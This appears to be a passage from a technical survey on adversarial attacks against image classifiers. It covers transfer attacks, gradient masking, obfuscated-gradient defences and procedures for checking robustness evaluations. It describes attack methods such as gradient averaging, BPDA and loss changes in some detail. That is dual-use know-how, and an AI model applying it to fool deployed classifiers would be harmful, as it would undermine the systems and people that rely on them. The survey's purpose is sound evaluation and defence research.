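Wu and colleagues propose that an ordinary network's gradient contains a lot of local noise. Two accurate networks should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, but each surface has its own small ripples, which strongly affect the gradient at any single point. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has one part of length 1 that points the same way as the target's gradient, and another of length 2 that is at right angles to the target's gradient and varies randomly from place to place. The cosine between the two networks' gradients is then 1/√5, or about 0.45. Averaging the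 surrogate's gradient over four nearby points halves the typical length of the random part and raises the cosine to about 0.71. At the same budget, the transferred example then increases the target's loss by 58% more, to first order.

They tested this on ImageNet by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting gradients. As the number of noisy copies increased, so did the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient. For attacks made on a DenseNet-121 and transferred to a ResNet-152, averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6%, with a perturbation budget of 15/255 and the same number of gradient computations for both attacks.

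In an experiment on one image, a ResNet-34's gradient was split into its local average and the remainder. A small step in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small step along the average also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not. White-box attacks can use both parts, while transfer attacks depend mostly on the local average.

Averaging should help little when the surrogate is already smooth, and random resizing can weaken an attack crafted on a robust surrogate. In the ImageNet experiments of *The Scissors Effect*, with a budget of 16/255, resizing raised the average success rate of attacks crafted on an ordinary surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered the rate for an adversarially trained one from 76.0% to 65.7%. The proposed explanation is that resizing pushes any gradient somewhat off course, so it helps overall only when there is noise to remove.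 The adversarially trained surrogate gave the higher success rate both with and without resizing.

Zhang and colleagues treat smoothness and alignment as separate properties, and training can increase one while reducing the other. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian (the curvature in the most strongly curved direction), averaged over images. They also adapt a theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises with alignment and falls with the surrogate's curvature. Because it uses the lowest cosine on any image, the bound is better for identifying what helps transfer than for predicting success rates.

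Their measurements show that different methods improve surrogates in different ways. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the input gradients of a ResNet-18 surrogate and those of an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and the success rate of PGD examples transferred from the surrogate to the VGG16 at 8/255.

| Surrogate's training | Cosine with target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
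| Input gradient penalty | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 91.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 96.6% |

The input gradient penalty raised the success rate by about 22 points but left the cosine almost unchanged. The improvement can therefore be explained by smoothness but not by alignment at the original image, because a gradient that changes slowly stays useful throughout the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, both input penalties made the loss much smoother than did sharpness-aware minimisation, which works on the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave better alignment, and combining it with the Jacobian penalty gave the best result in the table.

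If this explanation is right, smoothness should matter more at larger budgets, where the attack travels further. It did on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-50 as the target, the correlation between a surrogate's smoothness and its success rate rose from 0.54 at 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation with alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.76. On ImageNette the shift was smaller, and for some targets alignment mattered about equally at every budget. Across both datasets, smoothness and alignment together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success rates. Smoothness matters less at small budgets, which may be why the input gradient penalty produced a worse surrogate than ordinary training in one test at 4/255.

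The trade-off also helps explain why Roth and colleagues found penalised networks to be much better surrogates than adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, but Zhang and colleagues found that alignment with ordinary networks keeps falling as the training budget grows, even after most of the gain in smoothness. They suggest that training on altered images causes this fall in alignment.

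Other ways of altering the training images had a similar effect. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reduced the cosine in the table's setting to 0.036. With CutMix, the success rate was 37.6% at the mildest setting and 15.7% at the strongest. A gradient penalty avoids this effect because it smooths the loss without changing the training images.

Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose a strongly regularised surrogate is therefore sound only while alignment stays high. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) give another reason for caution in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, where they attacked image-recognition services from four cloud companies with 36,000 adversarial examples per task. ResNets with fewer layers were not reliably better surrogates, and a network of intermediate depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones. However, they measured complexity by the number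 of layers and weights, and a deep network can have a smooth loss. Their result is therefore evidence against using small networks as a stand-in for smooth ones, but not against using smooth surrogates.

Smoothness can also make defended networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for one another. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained groups of three ResNet-18 networks and limited how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. Tighter limits made each network more robust on its own, but attacks transferred between the networks more often. They link this to a bound on how differently two networks can respond to the same attack. If neither network's loss can change by more than L per unit of distance, an attack of size ε can widen the gap between their average losses by at most 2Lε.

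That bound is weak evidence for more transfer, since a small L also means the attack does little to either network. Their transfer rate also counts only examples that already fool the network they came from. If an attack fools the first network on 80% of images and 30% of those examples transfer, the second network fails on 24% of images. If smoothing changes these figures to 30% and 60%, the transfer rate doubles, but the second network fails on only 18% of images. So smooth networks can have a higher transfer rate between them even when each is better protected.

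### Shared features and model-specific flaws

A rival explanation is based on what networks learn rather than the shape of their losses. Some patterns in images, called non-robust features, help to predict the class but are so faint that a small perturbation can add or remove them. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so an example that changes one should fool many networks. Awad and colleagues use a version of this idea to explain why adversarially trained surrogates work well. In their explanation, attacks on these surrogates tend to change general features that many architectures use.

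Other adversarial examples may exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights without changing any feature of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs" and separate them from feature-based examples as follows.

1. They attack one network and keep the examples that succeed.
2. They train four more copies with the same architecture and method but different random starting weights.
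3. They measure how far the copies' average prediction moves between the original image and the attacked one.
4. They divide this by the typical distance between the copies' predictions for ordinary images of the two classes involved.

A score near 1 means that the copies assign the attacked image to a different class. A score near 0 means that their predictions hardly change, so the example probably reflects a flaw in the first network.

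This score defines flaws as examples that fail to fool the copies, so on its own it only relabels transfer. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for other differences between ordinary PGD examples and examples made deliberately not to transfer. They applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training to both kinds. The network still gave the ordinary examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. It gave the non-transferring ones that label only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

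They also trained new networks on adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's chosen class. When the attacker chose the classes at random, a network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 62.0% of normal test images correctly. With examples made not to transfer, the figure was 11.3%, about the level of guessing. Examples that transfer therefore seem to contain real information about the classes, which one would not expect from a purely geometric account.

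For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the mix depended strongly on the attack budget. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.1, the loosest of the three thresholds Crawford and colleagues use to identify flaws.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
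| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

Adversarial perturbations mostly exploit flaws when they are small and change features when they are larger. Sharpness-aware minimisation reduced the share of successful attacks that exploited flaws at the three smaller budgets. At 1/255, it also raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. Multiplying the shares by the error rates at that budget suggests that errors from flaws fell from roughly 22 to 6 in every 100 images, while other errors did not fall. At 5/255, accuracy was 0.7% with or without sharpness-aware minimisation.

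Crawford and colleagues tested whether the features themselves had become harder to change by using the copies' gradients to find the smallest perturbation that fooled the original network. Its average ℓ2 size was 0.38 for both ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore seems to remove flaws without making the network rely on more robust features.

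Some of the decline in flaws could instead come from the copies resembling the attacked network more closely. The copies were trained with the same method as that network, and Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation aligns networks' gradients more closely. The unchanged 0.38 supports the conclusion about features, but it does not show how many flaws the method removed.

### Where the explanations disagree

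The two accounts overlap. In example loss surfaces, Crawford and colleagues found that flaws were at sharp points, while feature-based examples were in regions about as smooth as those around ordinary images. Smoothing a network should therefore remove flaws, and averaging gradients should steer an attack away from them.

Changing what a network has in common with others can also make it smoother. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, trained a surrogate for one more epoch to match a second network's predicted probabilities. Adversarial examples made on the surrogate then transferred better and contained more of the coarse patterns that networks tend to share. But the surrogate's average input gradient also shrank, from 0.056 to 0.032 for a ResNet-50, although the training did not penalise gradient size. The better transfer could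 have come from either the shared patterns or the smaller gradients.

The accounts make different predictions about a defended target. Suppose the target's gradient has a part of length 0.3 that it shares with the surrogate and a model-specific part of length 0.4 at right angles to it, giving a total length of 0.5. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.05 and a transfer attack along the shared part raises it by 0.03. Halving the whole gradient halves both figures. If a defence removes only the model-specific part, the white-box figure falls to 0.03 and the transfer figure is unchanged. In terms of the first formula, this second defence makes the gradient smaller but raises its alignment with the surrogate's from 0.6 to 1.

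A defence that only removes flaws should therefore improve white-box robustness at small budgets and do little against transferred examples. Gradient penalties have instead produced larger gains against examples transferred from ordinary networks than against white-box attacks. They also protect at budgets where flaws are rare. An attacker could change the features of Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average ℓ∞ perturbation of about 3/255. Their sharpness-aware network had 0.6% accuracy at 8/255, while Finlay and Oberman's more strongly penalised network had about 41% accuracy at that budget. The networks and attacks differed, but a gap this large suggests that a strong gradient penalty does more than remove flaws.

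How much flaws can explain about failed transfer also depends on the budget. At 8/255, almost none of the successful examples against the ordinary ResNet-50 were flaws by Crawford and colleagues' measure. If the same was true of Roth and colleagues' undefended network, the examples made against it changed features that other ordinary networks use, and the penalised network resisted them because it was less sensitive to those features or used different ones. Lower sensitivity would appear as a smaller gradient, and the use of different features as lower alignment.

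Measuring both on the same networks would help decide between these possibilities, although the cosine may be a poor measure for robust networks. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient entries of robust classifiers cluster much more tightly around zero, which suggests that these classifiers ignore many pixels. They argue for recording which pixels an attacker can use instead of comparing exact gradient values. Crawford and colleagues did not test gradient penalties, but their measure of the perturbation needed to change features could be applied to a penalised ResNet-50. A result near 0.38 would group the penalty with sharpness-aware training, and one near 1.61 would group it with adversarial training.

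## When does resistance to PGD come from misleading gradients?

PGD can find an adversarial example only if the gradients along its path lead to one. A network can therefore stay accurate under PGD either because it is robust or because its gradients are masked. Causes of masking include rounding errors, an unsuitable loss function, randomness, and training methods that flatten the loss only close to each image.

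### A flat region around the image

Suppose an image has a single pixel value, and the loss is constant within 2/255 of it. Beyond that distance, in either direction, the loss rises with a slope of 100. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can then raise the loss by

100 · (8/255 − 2/255) ≈ 2.35

which is enough to make any ten-class classifier wrong. But the gradient at the image is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and so does PGD if it starts there. An adversarial example from another network that moves the value by 8/255 adds the full 2.35, because it does not depend on the target's gradient.

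A random start helps in this case. A uniformly random point within the budget lands on the flat part one time in four. From anywhere else the gradient points outwards, and PGD climbs to the edge of the budget. If PGD uses ten random starts, all ten fail only about once in a million attempts.

Random starts can be useless when an image has many pixels. Suppose the loss depends in the same way on the average change across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Random changes mostly cancel, so their average is typically about 0.08/255, well inside the flat region. A transferred example that raises every value by 8/255 would still add 2.35 to the loss.

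A nonzero gradient can also be misleading. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so a tiny slope towards the steep part of the loss is as useful as a large one. But if the loss rises steeply only to the right, and the nearly flat region around the image slopes very slightly upwards to the left, FGSM and PGD will both move left and fail to find an adversarial example.

### Flat losses and steep scores

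Sometimes only the loss is flat, while the raw scores still change with the pixels. An attacker can then succeed by using a different loss. This usually happens with cross-entropy, because its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its input gradient was exactly zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the raw scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective. In the AutoAttack tests, APGD on cross-entropy reduced this network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while targeted APGD on the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%.

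Ordinary training can produce the same problem. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. For one artificially generated mark, a ResNet-20 gave raw scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was therefore about 10⁻⁴³, which the software rounded to zero. The predicted probabilities then matched the label exactly, so the gradient was zero. For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was not zero.

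Mahmood and colleagues then ran APGD with two losses: cross-entropy and the difference between the two raw scores. The second is the DLR loss without its denominator, because the denominator requires at least three classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. Some networks were trained only on clear cases, and others were also trained on ambiguous marks.

| Network and training images | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
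|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear cases only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, clear cases only | Score difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Small convolutional network, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
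| Small convolutional network, with ambiguous marks | Score difference | 100 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero means the attack has failed. The first network became more accurate under cross-entropy attacks as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. The results for the ResNet-20 trained on clear cases are harder to interpret. Its gradients were zero at the first step for all 1,000 images, yet it also resisted the better attack at 16/255. PGD has nothing to follow when the gradient is zero, but the network may still be robust at that budget.

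Scaling the raw scores up makes zero gradients more likely. Scaling them down, as defensive distillation with a high temperature does, shrinks both the gradient and the gap in loss. PGD still works because it uses only the signs of the gradient, but a tester who measured only the gradient's size would wrongly conclude that robustness had improved.

Finlay and Oberman point out that distillation can also fail when the temperature is close to zero, which pushes the predicted probabilities to 0 and 1. The gap stays large, but the loss must rise extremely steeply somewhere between two classes, so their lower bound on the distance to an error approaches zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested distilled networks whose FGSM gradients rounded to zero, and these networks behaved like the low-temperature form.

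### Logit pairing and label smoothing

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed logit pairing, a group of training methods. Clean logit pairing pulls the raw scores (logits) of different ordinary images closer together, while the related logit squeezing penalises large scores. Both are fast because they need no attack during training. Later tests showed that they made the loss harder for PGD to increase but did not make the networks robust. Adversarial logit pairing, which pulls together the scores of an image and its attacked version, may give some real protection, especially when combined with adversarial training. The gain was much smaller than Kannan and colleagues had reported, and it depended heavily on the PGD settings.

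Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to 1 − δ and divides δ equally among the other classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.75, the targets are 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of the others. The network then needs to score the correct class only about 1.1 higher than each of the others.

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined strong label smoothing with single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They added random noise of up to six times the 8/255 budget to each image, took an FGSM step, clipped the result to within 8/255 of the original and trained on it. Label smoothing with δ = 0.75 raised the network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0% to about 75%. In Croce and Hein's tests, no CIFAR-10 network reached 60% under AutoAttack at that budget, even with extra training data.

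Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothed labels weaken the training signal, so the loss becomes smooth only near the training images and adversarial examples remain further away. They offer a proof that smoothing always shrinks the gradient with respect to the raw scores, but this is false when the network is confident. If the predicted probability of the correct class is 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score has size 0.01 for an ordinary label and 0.74 for a smoothed target of 0.25.

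The experiment is more convincing than the proof, but label smoothing cannot be the whole cause, because most of the masking disappeared when training used ten attack steps instead of one. Feature scattering, a defence from 2019, also combines label smoothing with a single-step attack. Croce and Hein measured its accuracy at 64.42% under APGD on cross-entropy but only 36.64% under AutoAttack.

### Single-step adversarial training

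Training a network on FGSM examples can lower its training loss either by making the network robust or by shaping the loss so that the FGSM step ends at a harmless point. The one-pixel loss that is steep on the right and slopes very slightly upwards to the left is an example of the second. FGSM moves left, where the loss stays low, so the training loss doesn't penalise the steep part. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, credit Tramèr and colleagues with an early description of networks that learn to make their gradients point the wrong way.

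The change can be abrupt. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one step had raised the loss almost as much as PGD's several steps. The Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained against FGSM collapsed similarly.

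To follow the change, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured

average of cos(angle between ∇ₓL(x, y) and ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The result is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and close to 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. It dropped sharply when the network collapsed. They call this measure gradient alignment, but it compares one network's gradients at two points, whereas the alignment that matters for transfer compares two networks' gradients at the same point.

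An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. This raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network again had 0% accuracy under PGD. Its proposers thought random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against PGD while forcing every pixel change to be exactly ±8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so varied perturbation sizes were unnecessary.

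They found a simpler explanation, which is that random starts shorten the perturbation. After clipping, a random start followed by an FGSM step is equivalent to changing every value by about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts, while the full 8/255 step gave 36.35%. They stopped all three runs early to avoid the collapse.

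The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that pushes the cosine towards 1. With this penalty, FGSM training no longer collapsed, even at large perturbation budgets, and the results came close to those of training with ten-step PGD. The penalty ignores the length of the gradient, so the loss can be steep as long as it is close to linear. FGSM finds the worst perturbation for such a loss, and training on that perturbation then makes the loss less steep. GradAlign therefore aids adversarial training, unlike an ordinary gradient penalty, which is an alternative to it.

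### Defences that break the gradient by design

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from how a designer built the defence. They describe three classes.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation that has no useful derivative, or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices at test time, so a single gradient is a poor estimate of the average.
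- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds each result into another round of network computation, which makes the whole system extremely deep.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all without formal guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attack on shattered gradients, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the defence normally in the forward pass but replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For randomised defences, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

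The network by Xiao and colleagues in the AutoAttack tests has shattered gradients. It uses k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) units, which keep the k largest values in a layer and set the others to zero. A slight change to the image can change which values are among the largest, making the output jump. The gradient describes the network only up to the nearest jump. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In the AutoAttack tests, robust accuracy was 39.99% under APGD on cross-entropy and 20.44% under Square Attack, which only compares outputs.

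Such a clear win for a gradient-free attack is unusual. Square Attack lowered accuracy more than APGD on cross-entropy did for seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. But for six of those seven, another gradient-based attack lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did, so their gradients were still useful to an attacker with a better loss or search method.

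If Square Attack beats a gradient attack by a small margin, that is also only weak evidence of serious gradient masking. On MNIST, it beat APGD with the cross-entropy loss on all nine networks, including the adversarially trained one by Mądry and colleagues, which had 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.57% under APGD.

### A differentiable front end

Gradients can be masked without jumps or rounding. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained this front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a very low learning rate. The front end hardly changed the images, and every part of the system was differentiable.

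A function can stay close to its input and still have a very different derivative. Take a front end that changes a pixel value x to

x + 0.001 · sin(5000x)

The function changes a pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness level, but its derivative ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative for about 44% of pixel values. An attacker who follows the gradient through it would often move a pixel the wrong way. The function only illustrates the principle and does not describe the trained front end.

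The table gives some of Boytsov and colleagues' results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, in per cent. Each random group contains three networks and picks one at random for each prediction or gradient. BPDA here means PGD with the front end left out of the gradient calculation.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
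| Random group of ResNet-18s | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Random group with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack. Choosing a network at random stops Square Attack, which compares the outputs before and after each change, because those outputs may come from different networks. Random selection doesn't stop PGD, but combining it with the front end stops both attacks. The combined defence kept 70% accuracy against AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks for random defences, followed by Square Attack, but an attacker who knew about the front end could reduce this to 3%.

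Adversarially training the classifiers before adding the front ends widened the difference. A random group whose classifiers had trained at 2/255 kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's attacks, but only 18.2% on adversarial examples that Boytsov and colleagues made without the front end and transferred to the full system. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, scored 71.1% at the time. RobustBench does not accept random defences, but developers may still run AutoAttack on them and trust the result.

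### Noise during training

Some networks become hard to attack with PGD because of random noise in training, even though they make no random choices at test time. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied a training method that protects the privacy of the people whose data it uses by limiting each example's influence on the weights and adding noise to every update. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.3. When one kind was trained with a lot of noise and a loose limit on each example's influence, the attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate. An earlier study had taken a similar plateau as a sign of robustness. The other kind showed no plateau at the same settings, so noisy training does not always mask gradients.

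Reinforcement learning produced a stronger effect in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The network learns from rewards instead of directly from the correct label. Training samples a class, half the time from the network's predicted probabilities and half the time uniformly, and gives a reward only if the class is correct. The weight updates make rewarded choices more likely.

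On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 250 steps of PGD rose from 5.00% with ordinary training to 55.77% with reinforcement learning. The ℓ2 budget was 7, which is 14 times the budget Croce and Hein use and large enough to change every pixel value by about 32/255. Real robustness of 56% at that budget would be extraordinary. In a transfer test, the network trained with reinforcement learning kept 48.84% accuracy on PGD examples made with its own gradients, but only 8.29% on examples made with an ordinarily trained network.

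Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to a combination of unstable gradient directions and small gradients. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 in the ordinary network and about −0.2 in the resistant one, so each step partly undid the one before. The attack used steps of length 0.3, so PGD would reach the edge of the budget in 24 steps if they all pointed the same way, but 250 mutually perpendicular steps would cover a distance of only about 4.7, and not necessarily in a harmful direction. Before the attack, the resistant network's average gradient norm was only about 10% smaller than the ordinary network's, but during the attack it stayed at about 0.1, compared with about 0.6 in the ordinary network.

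In their AutoAttack results, the advantage almost disappeared. Accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy was 16.71%, compared with 15.42% for the ordinary network. Under Square Attack it was 11.96%, compared with 11.6%. The Square Attack figures may be cumulative over all the attacks so far, because the two attacks before it have the same figure as each other for every network in the table.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training worked better, with 30.88% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the ordinary network, compared with 9.53% for adversarial training alone. Gradient masking cannot easily explain a gain against transferred examples, so the combination may provide some real robustness. But the adversarial training used single-step attacks of only 3/255, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning would improve on standard PGD training.

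### Do gradient penalties mask gradients?

There are good reasons to suspect that gradient regularisation can produce misleading gradients. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that several earlier defences that aimed for small gradients relied on gradient masking, and that researchers had become sceptical of the approach. An exact gradient penalty is also zero for the one-pixel loss at the start of this section, although an attacker can raise that loss by 2.35. In a ReLU network, the loss can start to rise steeply very close to a point where the gradient is small. A network can also reduce the penalty on its loss gradient by becoming more confident, which is how the ballot classifiers ended up with zero gradients.

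Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty is somewhat harder to satisfy in this way. It compares the loss at the image with the loss at a distance of 0.01, which is just beyond the flat part of the one-pixel example. If the flat part sloped very slightly towards the steep part, the penalty would measure an average slope of about 22. If the gradient were exactly zero, the method would have no direction to step in, and Finlay and Oberman set the penalty to zero. On a full CIFAR-10 image, a step of 0.01 also changes each pixel value by less than a twentieth of a brightness level, so the penalty would miss most steep rises in the loss within the attacker's reach.

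Finlay and Oberman answered the sceptics mostly with experiments. The penalised networks remained far more robust than the undefended one under their four attacks combined, including the gradient-free Boundary attack. They do not say whether PGD missed the closest adversarial example more often with penalised networks than with adversarially trained ones. That comparison would have tested more directly for gradient masking.

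They also estimated lower bounds on the distance to a misclassification, using the gradient and the error of the linear approximation. A failed attack makes a network look more robust than it is, but it cannot raise these bounds, because they do not depend on the attack. The table compares the average bound with the average distance their attacks needed on CIFAR-10, both in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Estimated lower bound | Closest example found |
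|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.12 |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

If the bounds are right, the true average distance for the more strongly penalised network is between 0.50 and 0.81. Even 0.50 is four times the distance at which attacks fooled the ordinary network, so masking cannot account for most of the improvement. The gap between the two columns leaves slightly more room for undiscovered adversarial examples than it does for the network adversarially trained at 8/255.

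The bounds are estimated from samples, which could miss a narrow steep region. In the ℓ∞ tests, the upper bound on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.30% for the network with the stronger ℓ1 penalty, but attacks caused 58.69% errors. This gap of about three points is too small to suggest that the bounds missed widespread masking.

Transfer tests also suggest that the penalised networks' resistance to PGD does not come from misleading gradients. A network with misleading gradients should be more vulnerable to some transferred examples than to PGD on its own gradients, as the network trained by reinforcement learning was. In Roth and colleagues' tables, every penalised network was most vulnerable to attacks that used its own gradients. On the CURE networks, query attacks did less damage than gradient-based ones, and accuracy under AutoAttack was less than three points below the reported figure.

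Penalised networks show a mild version of the one-pixel shape. In the Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty, the gradient grew faster along the path of an attack than in the adversarially trained network. An estimate of robustness that uses only the gradient at the original image would therefore be too high. PGD is much less affected, because it can follow the loss as it becomes steeper.

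## How can a tester tell real robustness from a failed attack?

When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, either the network is robust around that image or the attack is too weak. No single experiment can show which is true, but a tester can rule out the known ways attacks fail and try the attack on a network that is certain to be vulnerable.

### A test sequence

The sequence of tests below suits a classifier trained with a gradient penalty. Every test except the one that varies the budget should use the same images and budget.

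1. Run PGD with more steps, more random starts and other losses. Accuracy should fall and then level off. If it is still falling at the strongest setting, the search has not finished. If a loss on the raw scores does much more damage than cross-entropy, the network's confidence has probably made the gradient vanish.
2. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A perfect attack would then leave at most 10% accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes, so a higher figure means that the attack failed.
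3. Run AutoAttack. A result a few points below PGD's is normal. A much larger drop means that PGD missed many adversarial examples, and other attacks may find still more.
4. Run a query attack on all the images. AutoAttack gives Square Attack only the images that its other attacks failed on, so its total does not reveal how well Square Attack does alone. If the query attack beats the gradient-based ones by a clear margin, the gradients are misleading.
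5. Transfer examples from several surrogates, including an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and a separately trained network with the same gradient penalty. None of them should do more damage than an attack on the target's own gradients.
6. Design an adaptive attack that aims at whatever the defence changes. If it does much better than the standard attacks, their results were too optimistic.

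Using too few attack steps can by itself invalidate an evaluation. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated a test of an ensemble whose designers had used ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. AutoAttack had a related problem in transfer tests. It returned the original image whenever it failed on the surrogate, so some of the images a tester passed to another network would be unaltered.

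The query attack, Square Attack, is useful mainly for detecting gradient masking. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding its component attacks one at a time. On three adversarially trained networks, adding Square Attack raised the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. On a network with obfuscated gradients, it raised the rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

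The choice of surrogate greatly affects how well an attack transfers to a penalised network. In Roth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, penalised networks were much more vulnerable to adversarial examples made using other penalised networks than to those made using an undefended network.

An adaptive attack on a gradient penalty should be designed for the flat region that training creates around each image. The attacker could start further from the image, or average the gradient over many nearby points so that small irregularities cancel. Averaging worked well on Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps as the image changes. Pintor and colleagues averaged gradients over 2,000 nearby points and used more steps, which reduced the network's accuracy to 9% on 100 images, compared with 28% for AutoAttack's adaptive PGD on the DLR loss.

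### Testing the attack on a planted example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel et al., 2022) proposes a test for attacks, modelled on software unit tests. The test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it.

1. The tester keeps every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. For one image, the tester samples many points well inside the budget and at least one point on its edge.
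3. The tester trains a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, the tester skips the image.
4. The tester runs the original attack on this new classifier. Each edge point is an adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.

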